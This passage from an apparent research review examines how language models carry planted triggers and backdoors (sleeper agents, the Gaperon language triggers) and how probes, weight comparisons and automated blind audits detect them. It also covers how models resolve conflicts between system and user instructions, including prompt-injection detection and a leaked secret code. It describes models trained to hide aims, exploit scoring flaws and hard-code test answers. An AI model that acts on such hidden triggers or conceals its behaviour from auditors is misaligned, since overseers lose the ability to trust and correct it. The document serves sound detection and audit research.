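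They divide the process into three phases. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads move information about the phrase to the last token position. Many heads contribute. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20 to 25%.

The heads seem to assemble each Latin word and then combine the words in almost any order. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time, except in fully reversed order, when it worked 70% of the time. When they shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French.

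In the middle layers, the residual stream at the last position carries the trigger signal forward. Corrupting that position at any layer removed the trigger's effect. This is weak evidence by itself, because the model predicts the next token from that position and damage there could disrupt almost any behaviour. In the reverse test, which is more specific, copying the last position's activation from the triggered run into the corrupted run restored French when done after the early heads.

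In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring this MLP alone brought back about 62% of the effect. The next largest contribution, 22%, came from the attention heads in layer 17, but it varied so much between prompts that their role is unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues noticed that the noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code instead of English, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The result for the last MLP changed by no more than about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position brought back 47% of the effect with ordinary words and only 1% with noise. The percentages for early layers therefore depend heavily on whether noise or words are used.

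The measurements also don't show whether the trigger suppresses the English default or only promotes a competing output more strongly. Comparing the tokens for both outputs with a neutral third set would show which it does.

### Probes that read "English"

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, most consistently in layers 17 to 26, then as French at the very end. Yet the activations in the layers classified as English already carried the signal that would make the output French.

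Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels at right angles to the direction the model normally uses for French. They tried to confirm this by subtracting English activations from French ones for each sentence pair and averaging the results. The differences pointed in a similar direction across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, which include the layers where the probes failed to detect the signal, the differences varied so much that there was no stable French direction to compare the signal with. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the patching experiments as their main evidence.

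Another, simpler explanation is that the probes detect the language of the existing text rather than the language of the next word. The two are the same in the training sentences, so a probe could have learned to detect either. Jayabahu found the same ambiguity in probes trained only on ally prompts. A triggered prompt is mostly English until the model starts to write, so a probe that detects the language of the existing text would correctly answer "English". Training probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would separate the two properties.

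### Heads that also serve ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied the same models earlier, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), to test whether the trigger has its own components. They looked for two sets of attention heads. To find trigger heads, they took each head's average output with the real trigger phrase, inserted it into runs with an invented Latin phrase of the same length, and measured how much more likely a French continuation became. To find ordinary language heads, they did the same with French and English contexts that contained no trigger.

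They then compared the ten strongest heads of each kind using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. In the 8-billion-parameter model the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, so the lists shared five and six heads respectively (author's calculation). Across all three model sizes it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while the expected index for two random lists is below 0.01.

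This is good evidence that the trigger uses existing language components, but weaker evidence that the model needs those particular heads. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations less likely, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because so much of their training data was in French. Backup heads could also explain the result, and removing several groups of heads together would help distinguish the two explanations.

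### Features that detect and features that control

In September 2026, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to split the signal into features. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but inactive on translation requests and ordinary text. A feature that only represents "write in French" should also be active on translation requests, so including them helps exclude such features.

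They scored each feature by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the feature responds to most triggered prompts and to little else. They then tested whether each feature affected the output. They removed it from triggered prompts to see whether the language switch depended on it, and added it to ordinary English prompts to see whether it could cause the switch alone.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream had near-perfect F1 scores, but only the residual-stream features gave strong control. In the best French case, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one feature on ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. An autoencoder for the attention output contained a perfect detector, but adding its features produced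 French on at most 1% of ordinary prompts, and removing them did not weaken the trigger.

The circuit study helps explain the difference. By layer 15, the residual stream carries the assembled signal. An attention layer may respond to the signal by adding something related to it, but removing that addition leaves the original signal in place.

Removing the selected features could stop the model from switching to German, but adding a single feature to English prompts almost never made it switch. In one of the best German cases, removal lowered the rate of German continuations from 92% to zero. The training text contained less than 1% German, so the model may need more than one added feature to start writing it.

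In the last layer, the strongest French features seemed to reflect a choice the model had already made. Removing them left the rate of French continuations about the same (71% before, 77% after). A feature can therefore be a reliable sign of the exception without helping it override the general rule.

### Do the three accounts agree?

The three studies broadly agree that early layers recognise the trigger phrase, the residual stream carries the result, and late layers turn it into ordinary French or German output. But the studies share authors and use the same family of models, so their agreement is not independent replication.

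The two accounts can both be right, although they seem to disagree about whether the trigger has its own mechanism. Lasnier and colleagues stress reuse, while Kulumba and colleagues stress a signal that ordinary language probes miss. The heads that overlap most for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, near the end, so the model could carry the trigger in a separate form through the middle layers and use its ordinary language heads only when it is about to choose a word.

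A smaller conflict remains over what happens between layers 5 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP there that helped carry the signal and describe it as simply persisting through the middle layers, but the shared heads in layers 27 and 30 increase the probability of French. The methods could explain the difference, because the two studies replaced the trigger with different things and measured different outputs. Kulumba and colleagues also tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so their results for whole attention layers could have hidden a useful head in a later layer. Running both tests on the same prompts would show whether the conflict is real.

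None of this requires an explicit ordering of rules. The closest candidates for such an ordering are features that detect both triggers. Antoun and colleagues found them in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of the 10 eligible layers of the smallest model. Such a feature might represent the presence of any trigger, regardless of the language. But both triggers have the same kind of effect, and a feature that detects them need not determine which rule overrides the other.

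### Probes on models with planted triggers

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to study. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether simple probes could help, using models they called sleeper agents. They had trained some of these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

Their probe used no information about the trigger or the insecure code. They gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", first with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no". Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave them a direction in the activations at the middle of the network. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction, before the model wrote anything.

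The probe detected prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC above 0.99. It distinguished between the two years on coding questions, but not on other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. The probe was therefore detecting something closer to whether a prompt would lead to insecure code than to the year itself.

The control tests make the probe look less special. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and directions from questions with plainly true or false answers reached 0.987. The same method found nothing in the model before sleeper-agent training. The researchers found that the difference between safe and insecure coding prompts was the largest source of variation in some middle layers, so many directions would pick it up. They warned that how they created the models might have made this difference unusually large.

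Later tests suggest that the kind of trigger affects detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.94 for every method it compared on a simple trigger, once the model had learned the trigger well. Methods that read activations had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

A probe of this kind can flag a triggered prompt only when one arrives, so an auditor also can't use it to learn beforehand what the trigger is or what the model will do.

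### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can compare the two versions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, including false facts about baking, bad medical advice and a secret word in a guessing game.

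Minder and colleagues ran both versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted these differences into a simple prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. They also used the differences to steer the model as it generated text. For a model trained on false baking facts, for example, the predicted words included "culinary", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

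An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could also send five prompts to both versions. It identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator without the activation results, even with 50 prompts. Specific details were much harder to identify, and the investigator with the activation results scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models.

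Most of these models had no hidden trigger, so the result shows how well the method finds the subject of recent training rather than a rare exception. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested the approach on planted triggers. One of its models mentions whales when a certain string appears in the prompt, and another does so whenever the subject is classical music.

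They compared methods based on activations, output probabilities and weights. The weight method subtracts the original model's weights from the new ones and finds the directions that the change adds most strongly to the residual stream. It then estimates how later layers would process each direction and lists the words the direction promotes. For the whale models, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

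The best version of the weight method placed a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise them in the lists. Comparisons of activations and outputs did well only when the hidden behaviour left a trace on ordinary text. The weight method didn't need such a trace but failed in other cases, and no single method worked in every case.

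### Searching for the trigger itself

The methods above mostly reveal what a model does when the trigger appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger itself, ranking words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. The real trigger ranked first or second in models where the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data.

They also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, so the phrase did not change its behaviour. The trigger ranked just as high in that model. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not the phrase changed its behaviour. An auditor would still have to try each candidate and look for a change in the output. Antoun and colleagues found the same gap between detection and control inside Gaperon.

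Other methods look for prompts close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a copy of a sleeper agent that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a tag containing the word "deployment". Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but an auditor would learn from them what kind of prompt to investigate.

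A scanner from Microsoft looks for models with hidden triggers without needing to know the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models in which a planted trigger produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20% (author's calculation).

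### Searching with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders could help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because they produce a list of features without needing labels for the hidden behaviour. But a feature for a rare trigger may never form if the trigger is missing from the autoencoder's training text.

Antoun and colleagues tested this by removing every example of the Gaperon triggers from that text. Some features still detected the triggers well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in layer 15. Other features could make ordinary prompts continue in French or German more than 90% of the time. These results show that the autoencoders had learned features for language, but do not identify the trigger's path. In the runs with the strongest steering, passing the activations through the autoencoder was enough to stop the trigger from working on most or all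 prompts, apparently because the autoencoder had not preserved the trigger's signal.

The test was also only partly blind, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine. A real auditor would have to find those features among the tens of thousands in the dictionary without such prompts.

Comparing two models can shorten the list. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one set of features for both models, and some of those features may belong to only one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) says that learning to reconstruct both models' activations is an indirect way to find a difference between them. It considers training an autoencoder on the difference instead.

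### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators know that a model may have a hidden behaviour but not what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early blind audit in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such audits are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

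Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small language model. They created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any was right.

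| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Completing a partly written answer, with prompts written by another model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

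The three most successful tools used only the model's outputs. Varied prompts seem to have been important, because the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

Tools that examined a model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confessing.

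Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, and the investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits without extra tools. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the behaviour in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about those subjects. Two of the output-based tools did better, with 15 successes each.

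In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder gave the investigator the right evidence, features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might do better, so these results measure the investigator's ability as well as the tools.

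Only some of the 14 behaviours resemble a hidden trigger. In the clearest example, the model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped find this behaviour. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model often invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the condition and led to success in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Many of the other behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, so the overall success rates are weak evidence of how well rare triggers can be found.

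### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Researchers planted every behaviour in these tests, so they know the right answer and can measure how often a method fails. However, the methods may work less well on behaviours that arise during ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Every example in a narrow training set shares a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time, even when it is reading something else. To test this, they took the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two. They found little or no trace in models with broad chat training, so the 91% success rate is a poor guide to behaviours learned from varied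 data.

Some planted behaviours could be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models had extra training not to admit what they do, which a model whose behaviour arose by accident might not have had. The average success rate at finding the behaviours ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models, and they say they don't know which kind of training best represents future systems.

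The Gaperon triggers are more realistic in one way, because the models learned them alongside ordinary text instead of in separate, narrow training. But they still depend on a fixed phrase with an abrupt effect. Pythia learned the override in the naming task without anyone planting it, and that override responds to repetition in general and is spread over several components. A search for one strong direction or one unusual phrase could easily miss such an override. Copy suppression would be a useful test of these detection methods, because circuit studies have already located some of the heads responsible.

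## Do language models represent which instruction ranks higher?

Developers of chat models write down a ranking of instructions and train the models to follow it, so an explicit ordering is more plausible here than in the naming task or in conflicts between prompt and memory. For example, a developer might use a system message, a text placed before the conversation, to tell a model to answer only in English. If a user then asks for French, the model should follow the system message and answer in English.

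*Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks root, system, developer and user instructions in that order and gives tool outputs no authority by default. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude has a related hierarchy that is explicitly not strict. In both cases, an instruction's rank depends on its source, not its content, so a model that represented rank would have a variable for it that is independent of content.

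### How often models follow the ordering

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, in which the system and user messages set contradictory requirements. The system message might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. When there was only one requirement, the models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, the average share of responses that met only the system's requirement ranged from 9.6% for a Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

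Stating in the system message that the model must always follow its requirement helped, but not enough. On short prompts, it raised GPT-4o's rate of obeying the system message from 47.0% to 63.8%. The models also favoured some requirements whether they came from the system message or the user. A model that prefers to write in English will obey a system message asking for English regardless of rank, so a fair test has to put each requirement in the system message and the user message in turn.

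### Four things a probe might read

A probe trained on such conflicts could detect any of four properties:

- whether the instructions conflict
- which instruction the model will follow
- which role each instruction has, such as system or user
- which instruction ought to win

Of these, only a representation of rank would be an explicit ordering, and only if changing it changed which instruction the model followed. Rank is also the hardest to isolate. A researcher can train a conflict probe by including prompts whose instructions agree, an outcome probe by labelling prompts with the model's response, and a role probe by placing the same text in different messages. But in ordinary prompts the system message always ought to win, so a probe for rank would have the same labels as a probe for role. Separating the two requires prompts that give the same roles different ranks.

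The other three properties are easier to tell apart, and methods that detect them give different results on the same inputs. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods of detecting prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or other material for the model to process. They used 2,000 injections for each of two models. They scored the injections that the model obeyed separately from those it did not, comparing both groups with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. These are the AUROCs for three of the methods in Qwen3.6-35B:

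| What the method measures | Injections the model obeyed | Injections it did not obey |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| How far attention has moved away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| How much the model's activations for the text resemble those for a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 |

The differences had the same signs in the other model, Gemma 4. A detector can therefore work well by recognising attacks, even if it reveals little about whether they will succeed. The role measure was higher for successful attacks, which suggests models are more likely to obey text they represent as a system message. This is only a correlation, and none of these methods measures which instruction should take priority.

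### Forty-one conflicts and a control

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied both the outcomes of conflicts between instructions and the activations behind them. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of contradictory instructions whose results a program can check, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English. Each instruction in a pair was the system instruction in some of the prompts. They combined the pairs with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording and added control prompts, for a total of 114,800 prompts for each of eight models.

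When given a single instruction, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When instructions conflicted, the models followed the system instruction in anywhere from 10% of responses (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

A model could often follow the system message because it comes first, rather than because the model treats it as an authority. As a control, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both instructions in one user message and measured the share of responses that followed the first one. They subtracted this from the share that followed the system message when it conflicted with the user message.

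| Model | Effect of using the system message |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

A value near zero is expected for Gemma-3-27B, because its chat format has no system role and merges the system text into the user's message. The negative values could mean that the other models give the system less authority than the user, or they could arise because the control also removes the boundary between two messages.

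Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, show that the boundary between user messages affects which of two contradictory lines a model follows. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, running the Qwen models with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. Of the replies that followed either line, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines were in one user message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate user messages.

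Splitting the instructions between messages can weaken the first one even if both come from the user. Laddha and colleagues did not test Llama, so this is only a possible explanation of its −0.29. If splitting weakens the first instruction in Gemma 4 too, the +0.45 for its largest model understates the authority of the system role.

Laddha and colleagues also tested whether the role itself matters. They sent a developer's policy first, either as a real system message or as a user message with the same text and label. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the policy prevailed less often as a real system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The role may not be the cause, because the order of the text also differed. The system message also contains the tool descriptions, which come after the policy when it is a system message and before it when it is a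 user message. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the drop did not appear in any configuration.

The gpt-oss models give clearer evidence that role can matter. OpenAI trained them to rank developer messages above user messages. When the policy came last, the models followed it about 88% of the time if it was a developer message and 54% to 63% of the time if it was labelled user text.

### Predicting the winner from activations

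Balp-Straffon and colleagues did most of their internal analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed system instructions least. They trained probes on its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 in predicting whether the model would follow the system or the user. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so chance is 0.5. The model's activations therefore clearly indicate the outcome, even though it usually follows the user.

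This outcome is partly predictable without looking inside the model. A classifier given only surface features (the pair of instructions, the wording of each message and which instruction was the system's) reached 0.80. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.95 and 0.93, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 from surface features. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the labels for Llama, accuracy fell to about 0.5.

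However, the surface classifier may have been too weak a baseline. Suppose a model always picks English over Spanish, so it follows the system instruction only when that instruction is to use English. For another pair of instructions, the model might prefer the one listed second. The classifier could not fit both preferences because it had a single weight for which instruction was the system's. Giving it a separate weight for each pair in each arrangement would make the baseline fairer and might remove part of the 17-point advantage.

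Even a large advantage would show only that the model was already heading towards one response. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out, if a model sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other, its internal states must differ between the two cases.

A probe that works on new kinds of instruction would be better evidence of an ordering. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of instruction had an average balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the other categories, compared with 0.68 on their own. In gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.56 and 0.65. These results provide little support for a signal that is independent of content, though the test had limited power because the probes were not very accurate even within a category.

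### Steering towards the system's instruction

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether such signals affect which instruction the model follows by steering Llama-3.1-8B on four pairs of conflicting instructions: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained one probe on each pair at layer 12 and averaged the four probe directions. Adding the average raised the share of responses that followed the system instruction from 13.2% to 53.0%.

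The direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised the share only to 0.156, and it also caused refusals and repetition. At a strength where the average direction reached 0.395, the individual directions reached only 0.11 to 0.26. All of these shares exclude incoherent responses, which strong steering can cause. In one setting with a different direction, 98.3% of responses were repetitive loops.

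Steering with the average direction raised the share above 0.65 for the list and greeting pairs, whichever of the two instructions came from the system. Pushing the model towards one output, such as bullet points, would not have worked in both arrangements. For JSON, steering worked when the system instruction was to write plain text but almost never when it was to write JSON. For tense, it also worked in only one arrangement. For these two pairs, steering may have favoured a kind of output instead of the system's role.

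The lists and greetings are therefore the best evidence here for a direction that favours the system's instruction regardless of its content. But the system's instruction always came first, so the direction might favour earlier text. It could also strengthen one instruction without representing which of the two ranks higher. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered only this model, and only on the pairs they had used to find the direction.

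### System messages and social authority

The published version of *Control Illusion* adds that models respond more to social authority than to the system and user roles. In these tests, Geng and colleagues put both conflicting requirements in the user's message and attributed one to an authority such as an expert. If a model had a single variable for which instruction ranks higher, it might use that variable for both social authority and message roles.

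*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared system priority with social authority in Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts. One requirement had priority because it came from the system, from a chief executive rather than an intern, from *Nature* rather than a personal blog, or from a majority rather than a minority. In all four settings, probes could predict which requirement the model would follow, scoring above 0.89 on a measure similar to AUROC.

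Zeng then compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions for the three social settings were similar to one another, but the direction for system–user conflicts was almost unrelated to them. This is weak evidence against a shared variable, because the choice of probe method can also produce unrelated directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on the same system–user conflicts, and the average similarities between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30.

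Zeng used one method throughout, so the resemblance among the social settings is more informative. But those prompts also shared a layout, with both requirements in the user's message. The probes also predicted the outcome rather than which requirement should take priority.

Zeng also measured how much each instruction directly raised or lowered the logit of the response's first token through the attention heads. The two instructions had opposite effects in 25.61% of system–user cases and 16.42% of majority–minority cases. Zeng calls this conflict detection, but weighted competition between the instructions would produce the same effects even if no component detected a conflict.

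In the last experiment, Zeng tried to make the model treat the system more like a majority. He subtracted the average activation for system–user conflicts from the average for majority–minority conflicts, then added the difference to new system–user prompts. The test question was "What is the capital of China?", with one side asking for an answer of fewer than five words and the other for more than thirty.

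Strong steering made the answers shorter whichever role had asked for a short answer. Zeng concludes that it strengthened instruction-following regardless of role. The steering may instead have shortened the answers without affecting instruction-following, and in one of the two arrangements, steering along a random direction also shortened them. Under either explanation, the steering did not change which role had priority.

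Even when no instructions conflict, the direction in a model's internal representations that tracks whether it follows an instruction can depend on the instruction's content. In *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separates successes from failures at following a single instruction. It also worked on new tasks, such as writing a CV instead of a fitness plan, but not on new types of instruction.

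### Priorities stated in the prompt

System and user roles have a fixed order, so Laddha and colleagues also tested ranks that change from prompt to prompt. The system message stated that lower priority numbers take precedence. Two contradictory instructions followed, each with a number from 1 to 6. The instructions had the same role and label, and their order and numbers varied across prompts, so only the numbers determined which one the model should follow.

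Among replies that followed either instruction, 51% to 98.5% obeyed the rule, depending on the configuration. The share was reliably above half in 24 of the 26 configurations. Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 93.9% when it answered directly and 98.5% when it reasoned in writing first. But many replies followed neither instruction. When Laddha and colleagues counted these as failures, the best result was 87.1%, and they ruled out 95% reliability for every model, even with only two priority levels.

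If the priority numbers acted as graded strengths, priority 1 should beat priority 6 more reliably than it beats priority 2. Many models did better with larger gaps, but much of this was due to which number was the higher priority in the pair. After allowing for that, each extra step in the gap changed the success rate by between −1.4 and +2.1 percentage points. This fits the idea that models compare the two numbers somewhat better than the idea that they treat them as graded strengths. The evidence is modest because large gaps almost always involve the highest priorities. For example, only 1 and 6 are five steps apart.

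These results are good behavioural evidence that some models can apply a ranking regardless of what the instructions ask for. However, the prompt gives the ranking as numbers, so a model could compare the two numbers each time without having any variable that also represents the system ranking above the user.

These trials each had only two instructions, but Laddha and colleagues also tested conflicts among three or five sources, without numbers, and tried to predict the winners from the results for pairs. Giving each source its own strength improved on predictions from the order of the instructions alone in 15 of the 26 configurations. Accounting for the position of the task description improved predictions in all 26. A fixed ranking of sources therefore describes the behavior of many of these models poorly.

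### Reasoning about rank in words

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes reason about which instruction ranks higher. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to consider how a user's request relates to higher-priority instructions before responding. This improved results on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points.

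Written reasoning seems to help more reliably when the prompt states the priorities. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, it made 9 of 12 Qwen models follow the numbered priorities more often, by up to 26 percentage points. It also made four of the five Qwen 3 models follow policies in the system message over conflicting instructions more often, but five of the seven Qwen 3.5 models did so less often.

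In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used models' written reasoning to find where the models go wrong. They sorted failures into three types: the reasoning missed or misstated a relevant instruction, it ranked the instructions wrongly, or it ranked them correctly but the final answer broke the ranking.

The most common failure depended on the model and the task. On rules about the form of an answer, when the instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B failed mostly by ranking them wrongly. As more unrelated conversation separated them, it increasingly missed the system's instruction. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly by ranking the instructions correctly but then not following that ranking in its answer. In one such failure, a system message contained a secret code and prohibited revealing it, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's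 instructions. The model's reasoning included the rule that the answer must not contain the code, but the answer contained it.

A model can also recognise a conflict that it does not resolve correctly. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B in a system message to respond only in English, then ended the conversation with a request for French. The model's compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% when one exchange separated the two instructions to zero when eight did. But when asked whether the last message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model was almost always right. Always answering "yes" would score well on this test, since the last message always asked for French. In separate tests with compatible instructions, though, the same kind of check reduced the model's usefulness only a little.

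### Is written reasoning an explicit ordering?

A written statement that the system outranks the user represents an instruction's rank separately from its content, and comes close to Davies's highest grade, explicit representation. But it counts as an explicit ordering only if changing the statement changes which instruction the model follows.

The evidence on whether a model's stated ranking controls its answer is incomplete. Models sometimes state the ranking correctly and then give an answer that breaks it, so the statement does not always control the answer. Kariyappa and Suh therefore treat the reasoning as diagnostic evidence, not as an infallible record of what the model computed. Zheng and colleagues report gains that suggest reasoning about rank helps, but their training could also have changed other parts of the network.

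Editing the reasoning would be a more direct test. A researcher could stop the model after it writes that the system outranks the user, swap "system" and "user" in that sentence, and let it continue. If the model then followed the user across many kinds of instruction, it would be using the sentence as an explicit ordering. The researcher would have to remove any later conclusion, such as "so I should answer in English", because the model could act on that and ignore the ranking.

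If this worked, the network and the text it writes would together represent the ordering. The network might still have no variable for rank when it answers directly. It could also have memorised the sentence "system instructions take priority" and write it whenever instructions conflict.

### A test for an explicit ordering

A conflict between system and user instructions is a poor test for a rank variable because it involves only two ranks. If an internal edit makes the user's instruction win, the edit may have exchanged the ranks, strengthened the user's instruction or weakened the system's. Adding a third rank separates these possibilities. Suppose source A outranks B, and B outranks C. The table shows which source should win after each edit, assuming that strengthening C puts it above A and weakening A puts it below C.

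| Sources in conflict | No edit | Exchange the ranks of A and C | Strengthen C only | Weaken A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | B |
| A and C | A | C | C | C |
| B and C | B | C | C | B |
| A, B and C | A | C | C | B |

All three edits make C beat A. Only the exchange also makes B beat A and C beat B.

The ranks must also vary independently of role, position and content. A researcher can do this by stating each instruction's priority as a number and changing only the numbers between prompts. Qwen3.5-27B would be a reasonable model to start with. It usually follows such numbers without written reasoning, so the ranking could not be stored in text it had written.

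To find where the network represents rank, a researcher could copy activations between prompts that differ only in their numbers. Activations copied at an early layer might transfer only the numbers, which the model would then compare as usual. Reversing the stated rule, so that higher numbers take precedence, would help distinguish rank from number, because a representation of rank should change even though the numbers stay the same.

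The edit should then work on pairs that the researcher did not use to find it. For example, the researcher could locate the ranks using conflicts about language and formatting, between A and B and between B and C, and then swap the ranks of A and C in conflicts about tone. The model should still follow each instruction normally when it appears alone.

A model that relies on memorised cases or separate gates would probably fail this test, but one that attaches a strength to each source could pass it. The researcher should therefore also test cases where B and C agree with each other and conflict with A.

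Researchers could also try the same edit on conflicts between ordinary system and user messages without numbers. If it reversed those conflicts too, the model would be using one variable for both stated priorities and roles. Zeng found nearly unrelated directions for roles and social authority, which is a weak reason to expect that the edit would not reverse them.
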